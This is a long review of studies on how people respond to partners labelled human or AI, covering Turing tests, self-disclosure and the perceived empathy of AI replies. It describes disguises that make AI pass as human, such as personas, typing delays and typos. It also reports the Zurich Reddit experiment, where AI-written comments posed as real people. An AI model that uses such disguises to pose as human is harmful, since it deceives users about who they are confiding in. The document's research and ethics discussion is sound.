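*Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human* (Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 92 American women who had exchanged text messages with HeartBot, a program that teaches people about heart attacks. Its opening message gave the name HeartBot but did not explicitly mention AI. When a later survey asked whether they had texted a human or an artificial agent, 31 (34 percent) chose the human. With so few participants, the true share could be from about 25 to 44 percent.

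That result is striking because the partner had "Bot" in its name and an earlier survey had included a question about whether the women had used a chatbot in the past month. But research staff had also contacted the women and given them the number to text, which may have made them think a person would reply. The women also answered four to six weeks after the conversation. If a fifth of them had forgotten and guessed at random, those guesses alone would have produced "human" answers from 10 percent of the sample.

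The investigators wrote HeartBot's messages by hand in advance instead of using a large language model to generate them. The women who answered "human" were therefore wrong about their partner, although humans had written the messages they read.

Women who rated the messages as more human-like were more likely to think they had texted a human. Each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with about 2.4 times the odds of thinking so, while age, education and previous chatbot use did not predict the belief. Suzuki and colleagues take the link with the ratings as a sign that human-like messages shape the belief, but it is just as plausible that the belief shaped the ratings. The women rated the messages in the same survey in which they identified their partner, and one item asked whether the messages were human-like or machine-like. Women who had already decided that they were texting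 a person could easily have chosen "human-like" for that reason.

A group without a label is therefore a poor substitute for either labeled group, because the share of participants who think they are talking to a human varies. It was a third with HeartBot, but it can be close to zero.

### Turing tests and the believable human label

Turing tests measure whether people can tell a machine from a human in conversation, so they bear on whether participants will believe a false "human" label. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), participants talked for five minutes with either a human or a program. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time and ELIZA 22 percent. They judged real humans to be human more often than they did GPT-4, so despite the title, they had some ability to tell the two apart.

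Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen then ran a harder version, published in 2026. Each judge chatted with a human and an AI side by side and had to pick the human, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Dolan (2026) reports the results in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. After five minutes, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when its instructions told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without this persona, they picked it 36 percent of the time. In a replication with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations, judges picked GPT-5 with a persona 59 percent of the time.

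These judges knew that one partner was a machine and were trying to find it. Participants in a label experiment usually have another task and less reason for suspicion, so they should be more likely to believe a false human label. But their belief also depends heavily on the model's persona. If the model has only ordinary assistant instructions, many participants may not believe it is human. Researchers can add a persona, but then they are no longer testing the assistant that people actually use.

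The 73 percent is also the rate at which judges rejected the real human. Researchers therefore need to check whether participants believe a human label even when it is true.

Whether people detect an AI depends on the medium and the person. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations, and none passed as human. Synthetic voices were less convincing than real people even when they read scripts very similar to real human conversations, so the sound itself revealed them. The participants most familiar with AI identified their partners correctly 78.8 percent of the time, against 64.2 percent for the least familiar. In a label experiment, experienced users may therefore be the ones who disbelieve a false human label, and the instrumental-variable estimate would then mostly describe people who know less about AI.

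*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) collected 72,191 judgements on six kinds of task, including conversation and image captioning, and reports that the gap between humans and AI is narrowing. An older model's failure to deceive people is therefore weak evidence that a newer one would fail too.

### Cues that give a machine away

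Message length is one of the simplest cues to whether someone is talking to a person or an AI. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) placed people and AI agents in shared text discussions and asked them to identify one another. The AI agents wrote substantially longer messages, though their short ones often resembled human ones. People were right 72 percent of the time. A researcher can cap the length of replies, but that also removes detail that might have persuaded or comforted someone.

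Typing speed can also make participants suspect an AI. In *Beyond Words*, Zhou and Hu (2024) built three ChatGPT-based agents that differed in how their text appeared on the screen. One typed rapidly, and many participants called it "unreal". A second paused as if thinking, and a third paused and also deleted or replaced words. Participants liked the third best and found it more natural. They liked the second least, calling it "dumb" and "robotic". Pauses alone may therefore be a poor disguise when participants can watch the text appear. Kleinert and colleagues and Ballot and colleagues both used delays as only one part of the disguise.

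The evidence conflicts on whether spelling mistakes make a chat partner seem more human. Judges in Jones and Bergen's test tended to take small typos as a sign of a human, but most of the earlier chatbot studies that Zhou and Hu review found that typos made a chatbot seem less human. The judges were deciding whether their partner was human, whereas someone who already knows they are using a chatbot may see a typo as a defect.

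Researchers need to apply any such disguise under both labels, as Ballot and colleagues did with their rewriting.

### "Human" replies that an AI wrote

Some of the replies that are supposed to come from humans may also come from an AI. A partner paid to write sympathetic replies all afternoon has a reason to let a chatbot write them. In the invented comfort table, volunteers' replies scored 60 under the human label, and the AI's scored 72 under the same label. If volunteers secretly used an AI to write a fifth of their replies, their average would rise to 62.4, and the measured content effect would shrink from 12 points to 9.6.

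Reading the replies and removing suspicious ones would not work well. Suppose 20 of 100 replies come from an AI and screeners judge both kinds with 72 percent accuracy, the figure from the Turing Hotel study. They would remove about 14 of the AI's replies and 22 genuine ones, and about 9 percent of the remaining replies would still be AI-written. The genuine replies they removed would probably be the longest and most polished, so screening could make humans look worse than they are. Screening with software does not solve the problem either, since the AI examiners in the same study were right only 47 percent of the time.

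Participants can also paste in AI-written messages. In a study of self-disclosure, researchers would then count a model's words as a person's disclosure. It is better to prevent this by having people write in a supervised room, or by blocking pasted text and recording keystrokes, though a determined participant can still retype an answer from a phone.

### The ethics of deceiving participants

People cannot fully consent to an experiment that misleads them about who they are talking to. The usual safeguards are that participants agree to take part in a study, an ethics committee weighs the risks beforehand, and the researchers tell participants the truth afterwards (*debriefing*).

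Debriefing can itself hurt participants in these studies. A person who described an assault to someone they thought was a kind volunteer may learn that no person ever read it, and may feel foolish or find it harder to confide again. Kleinert and colleagues waited until data collection ended to debrief participants, which stops early participants from warning later ones but leaves people with a false belief for longer. Saying nothing about whether participants are talking to a chatbot can also mislead them. After the HeartBot result, Suzuki and colleagues argued that hiding a chatbot's identity is no longer ethical and recommended that health chatbots identify themselves explicitly and repeatedly.

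The best-known dispute concerns r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025 its moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly been posting AI-written comments there. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments over roughly four months. They earned 137 "deltas", the mark a user awards to a comment that changes their view.

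According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The forum's users had not agreed to take part in any study.

The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologized. They argued that revealing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that the subject's importance justified breaking the rule, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The forum's users were already asking for arguments against their views. The university at first supported publication, calling the insights important and the risks minimal.

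Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, replied that manipulating people by deception and without consent is not low-risk, and that the users' reactions showed it had caused harm. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University said the experiment had damaged the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are not arguing with bots. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research said in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database that the fake identities had misrepresented marginalized groups.

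The researchers' argument that the deception was necessary is strongest on the narrow point that a study of how people respond to an undisclosed AI cannot disclose it in each comment. The argument does not explain why they never asked the moderators, who said they had helped with other studies when researchers approached them first, and it does not justify inventing a rape victim. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on the forum's users. That approach cannot show whether the original posters would have changed their minds, but researchers can recruit people who agree to take part, as Boissin and colleagues did, and still hide the partner's identity.

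The experiment would also have been weak evidence for separating the effect of what a comment says from the effect of who readers believe wrote it. Every comment appeared to be written by a human, so there were no comments labeled as AI for comparison, and an invented life story changes both the argument and the reader's idea of who is making it.

A magazine report in the AI Incident Database says that the university's ethics board had advised the researchers to follow the forum's rules and later promised stricter reviews. The principal investigator received a formal warning. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers eventually apologized for the discomfort they caused, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data.

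Researchers can reduce the conflict by asking people in advance to accept that some of what they are told may be false. This gives participants a choice about being deceived, but it also gives them a reason to doubt the label. Researchers may then need a larger sample to measure the effect of a smaller shift in belief.

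## Do people reveal more to a partner they think is a machine?

*Self-disclosure* means revealing private facts or feelings. One common expectation is that people disclose more to a machine because it will not gossip or think less of them. Another is that they disclose less because it does not care about them and may not deserve their trust.

In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a bot interviewed 15 people. Five of them felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them, but some participants gave shallower answers because they felt no obligation to a human listener. The average effect of an AI label could therefore be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on who takes part and what they talk about.

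### Experiments that change the label

The best-known evidence that people open up to machines comes from *It's Only a Computer*, a University of Southern California study by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues. Participants talked to an animated interviewer on a screen, which asked about their background, then about symptoms such as poor sleep, and finally about happier things. In some sessions a hidden operator chose the interviewer's questions and nods from a fixed library, and in the others software did. Regardless of who or what was in control, the researchers told some participants that the interviewer was controlled by a computer and others that it was controlled by a person.

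People who thought a computer controlled the interviewer scored lower than those who thought a human did on fear of being judged (16.5 against 18.6) and on impression management, or presenting oneself in a flattering light (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a computer or a human actually controlled it had no detectable effect on either score, but did affect how usable people found the system, because the software made more mistakes than the human operators.

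This is a label effect, but it may be smaller or less certain than it looks. The paper reports an effect on fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but its own means and standard errors imply about 0.4. The researchers also analyzed only 154 of the 239 people they recruited, partly because they dropped everyone who failed the manipulation check. This may have left the human-label group with the people who found the interviewer most lifelike, and perhaps most intimidating.

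Participants given the human label were also told that a colleague in another room would see and hear them. One of them remarked, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The experiment may therefore measure the effect of being watched by a stranger more than the effect of confiding in one.

Neither score measures what people revealed. Lucas, Gratch, King and Morency (2014) appear to report the same experiment in a journal article. They add that people who were told they were talking to a computer showed their emotions more intensely, and that observers rated them as more willing to disclose. USC Today described them as more honest about their symptoms, but showing this would require knowing which symptoms they really had.

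Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) randomly assigned people to talk either about their feelings on something that worried them or about their schedule for the day. Every partner was human, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to a chatbot. People disclosed just as much to the supposed chatbot, according to Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, which one of the researchers wrote. Talking about feelings also left people feeling better and more understood than talking about their schedule, to the same degree whether they thought their partner was a chatbot or a person.

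*Replika in the Metaverse* reports that the study had 98 participants. With that many people, the difference between the two labels has a standard error of about 0.2 standard deviations, so even an estimate of zero would be compatible with a true effect of up to 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, which is as large as the effect on fear in the California experiment. In a Stanford dissertation, Ho (2018) reports that disclosure behavior and future well-being differed with the partner's identity. For both reasons, the published result does not prove that the label is irrelevant.

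A third experiment found that people disclosed more when their partner was presented as human. Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, had 22 participants each hold two short conversations with the same program, presented once as "Chatbot D12" and once as "Sam", a human research assistant. Participants wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found Sam more comforting. However, their messages to D12 were more emotional, and they rated D12 as friendlier.

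Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that most participants suspected both partners were chatbots. Laban concludes that the introduction itself changed their behavior, whether or not they believed it. That is possible, since people may respond to a human name out of habit, as Nass and Moon's theory predicts. But someone who thinks Sam is probably a bot may still write a fuller answer in case a person is reading. Participants may also have done what they thought the experimenters wanted.

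### Comparisons that change more than the label

*Digital Confessions* (2024) compared human and chatbot partners at two levels of empathy, with 286 participants. People rated their own disclosures as equally intimate with either partner. They feared judgement less from the chatbot but trusted the human more. The safest reading is that the study compared the partners themselves, rather than the effect of being told that a partner is a human or a chatbot.

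In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation. All read the same script, which ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others did not. Some imagined talking to a doctor in person, some saw the exchange as a text chat with a doctor, and some saw it as a chat with "MindGuideBot". Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 in person, 4.23 with the doctor by text and 3.85 with the bot.

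Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people are less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans. Their data support this only when the human is a doctor seen in person, and that comparison also changes the medium. The text chats with the doctor and the chatbot differed in little except the label, and the 0.37-point gap in willingness to disclose was not statistically significant (95 percent interval −0.09 to 0.83). The label may also have failed to convince people. People rated on a seven-point scale whether they had chatted with a "machine-based agent". Those who saw the doctor's text chat averaged 5.12, not far below the 5.92 of those who saw the chatbot's. Some in the doctor group may have agreed only because the chat took place on a phone.

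Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 21 results on self-disclosure from nine studies. People disclosed 0.025 standard deviations more to machines than to humans, with a 95 percent interval from −0.16 to 0.21. This rules out a large average difference in either direction, at least for studies published by 2024. The review accepted studies using working programs, imagined conversations or humans posing as machines, so its estimate does not isolate the effect of believing that the partner is a machine.

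An average near zero can also hide large effects that cancel out. Suppose a third of people fear being judged and write 60 more words to a machine, while everyone else writes 30 fewer because they see no point in confiding in one. The average difference is zero, even though the label changed how much everyone wrote.

The studies therefore differ both in what they varied and in what they counted as self-disclosure:

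| Study | What differed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratch and colleagues | Label, crossed with the actual operator | Fear of judgement, impression management | Both lower with a supposed computer |
| Ho, Hancock and Miner | Label only | Disclosure in a chat | No difference found |
| Warren-Smith and colleagues | Label and name, same program | Number of words | More to the supposed human |
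| *Digital Confessions* | Partner | Self-rated intimacy | No difference found |
| Alsaad and colleagues | Label, and in one group the medium | Stated willingness | Highest in person, unclear for the label alone |

### The fear-of-judgement explanation

The usual explanation for greater openness towards machines is that people who believe someone is evaluating their answers fear looking bad, so they leave things out or make their answers more flattering. An AI label would prevent this by removing the belief that someone is evaluating them.

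Survey researchers found evidence for this without using a machine. Gratch and colleagues describe a technique in which an interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes the answer on a sheet that goes into a sealed envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though the interviewer is present and someone will read the sheet later. Their honesty seems to depend on whether anyone is judging the answer at that moment.

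There is good evidence that people expect less judgement from an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 1,894 people to recall a recent emotional experience and rate what it would be like to share it with a human stranger or an AI. Participants expected the human to be much more judgemental (by 0.71 standard deviations) but also more supportive (by 0.43).

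These averages combine two groups with different expectations. People who preferred to tell an AI expected much more judgement from a human than from an AI, a gap of 1.17 standard deviations, while people who preferred to tell a human expected about the same from both. The explanation would therefore predict that an AI label helps the first group open up and does little for the second. *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure* (2010) found a similar split in behavior. Socially anxious people revealed more, and more intimate, information to a virtual human than to a real person on video, while less anxious people showed no such difference. That study changed the partner as well as what people believed about it, so the result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of the label.

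The evidence is weaker for the last step, that less fear leads to more disclosure. In *Digital Confessions*, people feared the chatbot's judgement less but did not report telling it anything more intimate. Only perceived anonymity directly predicted how intimate their disclosures were. Lower trust may have cancelled the benefit of lower fear, or people may have had little fear to begin with. Someone typing to a stranger online already has a good deal of protection, which the California participants lacked when they thought a stranger was watching them on a screen. This seems the most likely reason the label mattered in California but not in Ho's online chats.

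### Other reasons for the conflict

The topic probably matters too, since admitting to drug use is riskier than describing one's job. Gratch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler in which people disclosed more on computer forms than through traditional methods, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatized matters. *Better Data from AI Users* summarizes a 2016 study by Pickard, Roster and Chen in which people preferred an avatar interviewer for more sensitive topics and a human for less sensitive ones. This pattern fits both the California interviews about symptoms and the study by Warren-Smith and colleagues, which covered work, social life and personal goals.

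The results from Alsaad and colleagues do not fit this explanation. Hallucinations are among the most stigmatized things a person can report, yet the interval for the difference between the two text chats allows the bot an advantage of at most 0.09 points. However, an imagined question may not embarrass anyone. A better test would randomize both the label and the sensitivity of the topic in a real conversation. Ho, Hancock and Miner came closest by comparing conversations about feelings with conversations about schedules, but with 98 people they could reliably detect only an interaction larger than about 1.1 standard deviations.

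The order of conversations is a concern only in the study by Warren-Smith and colleagues, whose participants met both partners. Comparing people with themselves removes differences between talkative and quiet people, so 22 participants can reveal a smaller effect. But people may tire, or learn from the first conversation what the second will be like. If a coin toss decided each person's order, there was a 29 percent chance that at least 14 of the 22 met the same partner first. Suppose people write 20 fewer words in their second conversation. If 14 people met Sam first and 8 met D12 first, Sam would receive about 5 more words on average because of order alone. Meeting both partners also makes the contrast between them obvious, and participants may exaggerate it in how they respond.

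The label experiments all measured first meetings, so familiarity cannot explain why they disagree, but it may limit how far they apply to everyday chatbot use. Laban told Dolan that in earlier work people tended to disclose more to a human than to a robot or chatbot at a first meeting. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes a study in which people talked to a robot ten times over five weeks and disclosed more over time, though they might have opened up to a human just as quickly. Gratch and colleagues mention an opposite result, in which patients who repeatedly used a virtual human increasingly gave socially desirable answers, while those who used a text-based system did so less and less.

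The choice of measure could reverse a study's conclusion. Warren-Smith and colleagues counted words and found more self-disclosure to the supposed human. If they had looked only at how emotional the words were, they would have found more to the chatbot. Word count doesn't show how personal a disclosure is, because someone can write a hundred words about the gym and eight about wanting to die. People also write longer and more polite messages to humans in general, so some of the extra words to the supposed human may reflect politeness rather than greater disclosure. Less politeness could also explain the slightly shorter replies that Kleinert and colleagues recorded under the AI label.

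Self-ratings of intimacy are as hard to compare across labels as ratings of warmth. A better method would be to have coders judge how private each statement is without knowing the label. But coders can't tell what a participant left out, so the strongest studies would ask about something researchers can check against records.

### Privacy and emotional reliance

People can feel safe from judgement without having privacy. In the California experiment, believing they were talking to a computer made some participants less afraid, even though a hidden operator was following the interview. A chatbot user can make a similar mistake by assuming that the conversation isn't recorded because no one is listening.

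In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), people with AI partners made this comparison, saying that a human might gossip or share screenshots of a chat. One trusted the AI partner more than a best friend. But conversations with an AI can be easy to search. For a 28-day study by Shi and colleagues, OpenAI supplied the conversations of 981 volunteers, and automated classifiers identified messages in which they disclosed personal information, thoughts or feelings. The volunteers had agreed to take part, but the same methods would work on anyone's stored chats. Users who are told only that their partner is an AI do not learn who can read the record, and they may become less careful as a result.

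What a chatbot says can also lead people to reveal private information. When AI partners shared more about themselves, their users felt invited to do the same, and some AI partners encouraged disclosure when users asked them about privacy. Almost all the people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic. A few used only text because they found it too easy to reveal things unintentionally by voice. This evidence comes from people's own accounts of why they talked, and they knew throughout that the partner was an AI. It suggests that the chatbot's words affect disclosure in a way that reminding users they are talking to an AI would not remove.

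Confiding in an AI may also make people more likely to do it again. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned the 981 volunteers to talk to ChatGPT every day about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6 to 43.2 percent in the personal group and barely changed in the impersonal group. People who disclosed more feelings were also more likely to choose an AI afterwards, but this is a correlation, and they may already have been starting to like the AI more.

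In shorter experiments, the same team assigned people to a five-minute conversation with either an AI or a human stranger, regardless of which they had wanted. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI for a future emotional conversation, against 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues present this as evidence that using an AI increases the preference for it. But about 68 percent of the AI group and 62 percent of the human group had wanted an AI beforehand, so most of the gap came from people who talked to a human and became more willing to do so again. However, the questions before and after were not worded identically.

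Those people also rated human listeners as about one standard deviation less judgemental after the conversation than before it, even though the support they received was no better than they had expected. Someone who always takes embarrassing problems to a chatbot would have fewer chances to find out that a human listener is less harsh than they fear.

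## Are the same kind words worth less from a machine?

In experiments on emotional support, readers often rate AI-written replies as more empathic than human-written ones, but they rate the same reply lower when they think an AI wrote it. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of recent studies, reports that people still prefer to get empathy from a human, even though they sometimes rate the AI's more highly.

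### Better replies under a worse label

*AI can help people feel heard*, by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), measured the two effects separately. Each participant described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply from a human or an AI, labeled as human or AI regardless of who wrote it. The AI's replies did better on every measure, including how heard and understood people felt and how connected they felt to the responder, but the AI label lowered the ratings.

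When AI and human replies were both labelled truthfully, people felt about equally heard, according to a summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, by Ovsyannikova and colleagues. The positive effect of the AI's wording therefore roughly offset the negative effect of its label.

The two effects won't always cancel, because the content effect depends heavily on who writes the human replies. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), used truthful labels throughout. In the first two of its four studies, five undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, 40 each, and participants rated the AI's replies 0.8 to 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale. The AI's lead shrank to about 0.2 points in the third study, which used better human replies, some written by trained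 crisis responders and others selected by raters as highly empathic.

In the experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of crisis responders, even when the replies were labeled by source. But the responders were telephone volunteers, who did not usually help people in writing. The readers were also judging replies to someone else's troubles and did not need comfort themselves.

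### How much the human label adds

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on the label alone, with nine studies and 6,282 participants. Participants described emotional situations and read AI-generated replies labeled as coming from a human or an AI. In Study 1a, they waited 60 seconds while another participant or an AI supposedly wrote to them, but GPT-4 wrote every reply, with instructions to show understanding, shared feeling and care.

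Participants rated the reply 0.34 standard deviations more empathic when it was labeled as coming from a human. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the human-label group would give a higher rating than one from the AI-label group about 60 percent of the time. The effect was somewhat larger, at 0.43, for "positivity resonance", which combines mutual warmth and trust with a sense of being uplifted together. Across the studies, human-labeled replies also felt more supportive and left people with more positive and fewer negative emotions. The pattern held with different reply lengths, delays and language models.

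In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Stanford doctoral student Dora Zhao (2025) repeated the study with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the replies. Zhao recruited 348 people and analyzed 272, after excluding 66 for failing an attention check and a few others. The human label raised the empathy rating by 0.47 standard deviations and positivity resonance by 0.37. At this sample size, the 95 percent interval for the first figure runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7, so the replication confirms the effect but does not show that it has grown.

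### When people suspect that a "human" used AI

Rubin and colleagues also found that the more people believed AI had helped write a reply labeled as human-written, the less empathic and supportive they rated it, even though nobody had suggested to them that AI had helped.

Zhao reports no significant effect of such suspicion, but tested a slightly different question, whether suspicion of outside help mattered more under the human label than under the AI label. The published coefficients imply that, under the human label, people who were one standard deviation more suspicious rated the reply about 0.3 points lower on the ten-point scale. That estimate is about 2.1 standard errors from zero. The replication therefore agrees with the original result better than its summary suggests.

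Neither finding shows that suspicion causes the lower rating, because finding a reply flat may lead a reader to decide that an AI wrote it. In *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression* (Bower and Steyvers, 2021), people rated jokes and guessed who had written them. They gave their highest ratings to the jokes they attributed to humans and their lowest to those they attributed to AI. But when the researchers labeled the same jokes as human-written or AI-written, the ratings did not differ, so people had apparently inferred the author from the quality of the joke.

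Better evidence comes from randomly assigning what readers are told about AI involvement. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* included a label saying that a human and an AI had produced the advice together. In its first study, with 350 people per label, this lowered rated empathy by 0.26 standard deviations compared with a human label. An AI-only label lowered it by 0.27, so saying that a human was also involved made almost no difference. The experiment concerned medical advice, and people might judge a friend who got help with wording a condolence note more or less kindly.

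### Choosing the reply they rate lower

In the studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants chose between a "HUMAN" and an "AI" deck of replies and received a reply from the deck they picked. They chose the human deck 57 to 62 percent of the time, although they rated the AI's replies higher. In the first three studies they made 16 or 20 choices in a row, so they could have learned which deck's replies they liked more.

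In the fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should respond to each. They knew they would later receive real replies to two of the six. They chose the human 58.4 percent of the time, but those who got a reply from each source rated the AI's reply 0.26 points higher, both for empathy and for how heard it made them feel.

This "paradox" is milder than it sounds, partly because about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose the AI most of the time. The ratings also come only from replies that people had chosen to receive. Someone who took a work problem to the AI and a bereavement to the human would be rating replies to different needs. Participants who always chose the human never rated the AI, so the studies cannot show how they would have felt about its replies.

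Rubin and colleagues offered people a choice between an immediate AI reply and a human reply after a wait. Nautilus reports that 40 percent were willing to wait up to two years for the human, while the other 60 percent preferred the immediate AI reply. The 40 percent figure probably reflects a strong preference for a human reply, since it is hard to believe that many people would really wait that long.

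According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, people who chose a human expected to be better understood and cared for, and to feel less lonely. People who chose the AI mostly wanted speed or were curious. Some participants chose to wait for a human who would read what they had written but not reply, so the quality of a reply's wording cannot explain their choice.

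### Why would the label matter?

One proposed explanation is effort. A person who writes a thoughtful reply gives up time, which shows that the recipient matters to them, while an AI gives up nothing. Wenger and colleagues found that people thought replies were more empathic when the replies seemed to have taken more effort, especially when a human had written them. But in all four studies, participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have been judging how much work the text would have taken a person.

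This counts against the idea that people dismiss AI replies as effortless, but it doesn't show whether perceived effort explains the label effect. The AI's replies differed from the humans', and longer or more detailed text can seem to have taken more effort whatever its label. To find out, researchers would have to label identical replies as human or AI and ask participants how much effort they think went into them.

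A second explanation is that people want someone to share their feelings and care about them, and do not believe an AI can. Rubin and colleagues tested this by having the AI write replies that each emphasized one kind of empathy. When a reply mainly showed an understanding of the person's feelings, the label made almost no difference. The label mattered more when the reply expressed shared feeling or concern. A reply like "I feel for you" makes a claim about the writer, whereas one like "I can see why that hurt" can be accurate whoever writes it.

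Zhao found a similar pattern within a single kind of reply. The label significantly changed ratings of shared feeling and care, but not of understanding (p = 0.078). This is weak evidence, because the write-up does not report a test of whether the three label effects differed from one another.

A closely related question is whether a reply is authentic, meaning that the feeling it expresses is real. Anat Perry, one of the researchers behind the nine studies, argues that a chatbot that says it shares your pain is faking, because it has no experience of its own to draw on. Others, including Wenger and colleagues, ask instead whether the recipient feels comforted, and point out that an AI does not get tired of listening. Their own data partly support both views, since the AI led clearly on most ratings but did not reliably beat good human replies on how authentic they felt or how connected people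 felt to the responder.

The authenticity explanation also accounts for the people who only wanted someone to read what they wrote, since they valued the attention of someone who could understand. It fits less well with the study by Warren-Smith and colleagues, in which giving a chatbot a human name made it more comforting even though, according to Dolan, most participants suspected that no human was behind it.

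A general dislike of anything labeled as AI is the simplest explanation, but it fits only some of the results. The medical-advice experiment gives it some support, because the AI label lowered ratings of reliability (0.28 standard deviations) as much as ratings of empathy, and advice can be reliable without shared feeling. But the label did not affect ratings of how comprehensible the advice was or how funny Bower and Steyvers' jokes were, which a general dislike should also have lowered.

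### What brain recordings of jokes can add

People filling in a rating scale may hide a prejudice against AI or fail to notice it. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *A funny companion*, therefore recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people read Mandarin puns. One group believed an AI companion was telling the jokes and the other believed a human peer was, but a program showed both groups the same material. Participants saw a setup, tried to guess the four-character punchline, then read it and rated the joke.

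The 57 people in the analysis rated the puns about equally funny under either label. On a five-point scale, they rated puns 1.94 points funnier than ordinary sentences in the AI group and 1.63 points funnier in the human group. The difference between the groups favored the AI but was not significant (p = 0.088).

The recordings did differ between the groups. The scalp signal usually dips about 400 milliseconds after a word that does not fit its context. Puns deepened this dip, called the *N400*, by 1.31 microvolts in the human group but only 0.26 in the AI group. A later rise, the *late positive potential*, often accompanies emotional engagement. Puns increased it by 0.27 microvolts in the human group and 2.68 in the AI group.

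The smaller N400 and the late rise could mean that people worked less hard to understand the AI's jokes and then enjoyed them more, but there are other explanations, several of which Rao and colleagues discuss. Participants had just guessed the punchline, so a smaller N400 might mean that they took less notice of being corrected by an AI. Surprise and novelty can also produce a late rise, and participants may have been surprised that a chatbot could make a good pun on a Chinese idiom.

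The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The main analysis used readings from dozens of electrodes per person and did not allow for people differing in how strongly they react to puns. Its test statistics were 12 and 15, where about 2 is enough for significance. When the researchers averaged the electrodes within each region, the statistic for the late rise at the front of the head was 2.4, which is still significant but much less decisive.

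For emotional support, the more useful result is that participants did not rate the jokes lower when they were labeled as coming from an AI. A joke can be funny whether or not its teller cares about the listener, so this result fits the view that the label matters most when the words express care. The brain signals cannot show whether a sympathetic message would comfort anyone, because nobody in the experiment needed comfort.

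### Does a lower rating mean less relief?

When readers rate how empathic a reply is, they are partly judging the sender. A reader could give an AI a low score because machines have no feelings, and still be comforted by its reply. The emotions that Rubin and colleagues measured suggest that the label changes how people feel, at least right after reading. But Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found the opposite in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*.

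In the first study, 600 employed Americans imagined arriving late for work and heard a recording of a supervisor being rude to them. They wrote about it to a supposed coworker or AI system, then heard the same supportive message in either case. Those who thought it came from an AI reported less anxiety (by 0.57 standard deviations), less stress (0.37), less negative emotion (0.28) and less fear of being judged. A second study, with 1,099 people, found smaller differences in the same direction, whether the supposed human was a coworker or a stranger on a support hotline.

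The findings may conflict because the studies involved different kinds of situations. Someone whose boss has just scolded them for being late may worry that the listener will blame them too, and an AI label removes part of that worry. Participants in Rubin's studies chose which emotional experiences to describe, and many of those may have involved no blame. An experiment could test this by assigning people to describe either an embarrassment or a loss and then varying the label.

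The first two studies by Raveendhran and Foulk are also limited. They date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and participants only imagined the encounter. Neither study compared the supportive message with no message, so perhaps the AI did not soothe people, and the supposed human made them more nervous instead.

With real partners, the advantage disappeared. In the third study, 448 people described a bad encounter of their own and got one reply from either a human or GPT-3.5 Turbo, truthfully labeled. Those who wrote to the AI feared judgement less, but the groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, stress or negative emotion. The data rule out differences larger than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Raveendhran and Foulk report that the AI improved well-being indirectly, by reducing fear of judgement. Since there was no overall difference, either something else offset that benefit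 or the link between fear and distress is not causal.

In two later studies, everyone chatted with the same GPT-4o chatbot, which the researchers presented either as an AI or as a trained hotline worker. The AI label raised ratings of how far the chat partner had exceeded expectations for empathy. In the second of these, it also raised ratings of how effective the support was by 0.33 standard deviations.

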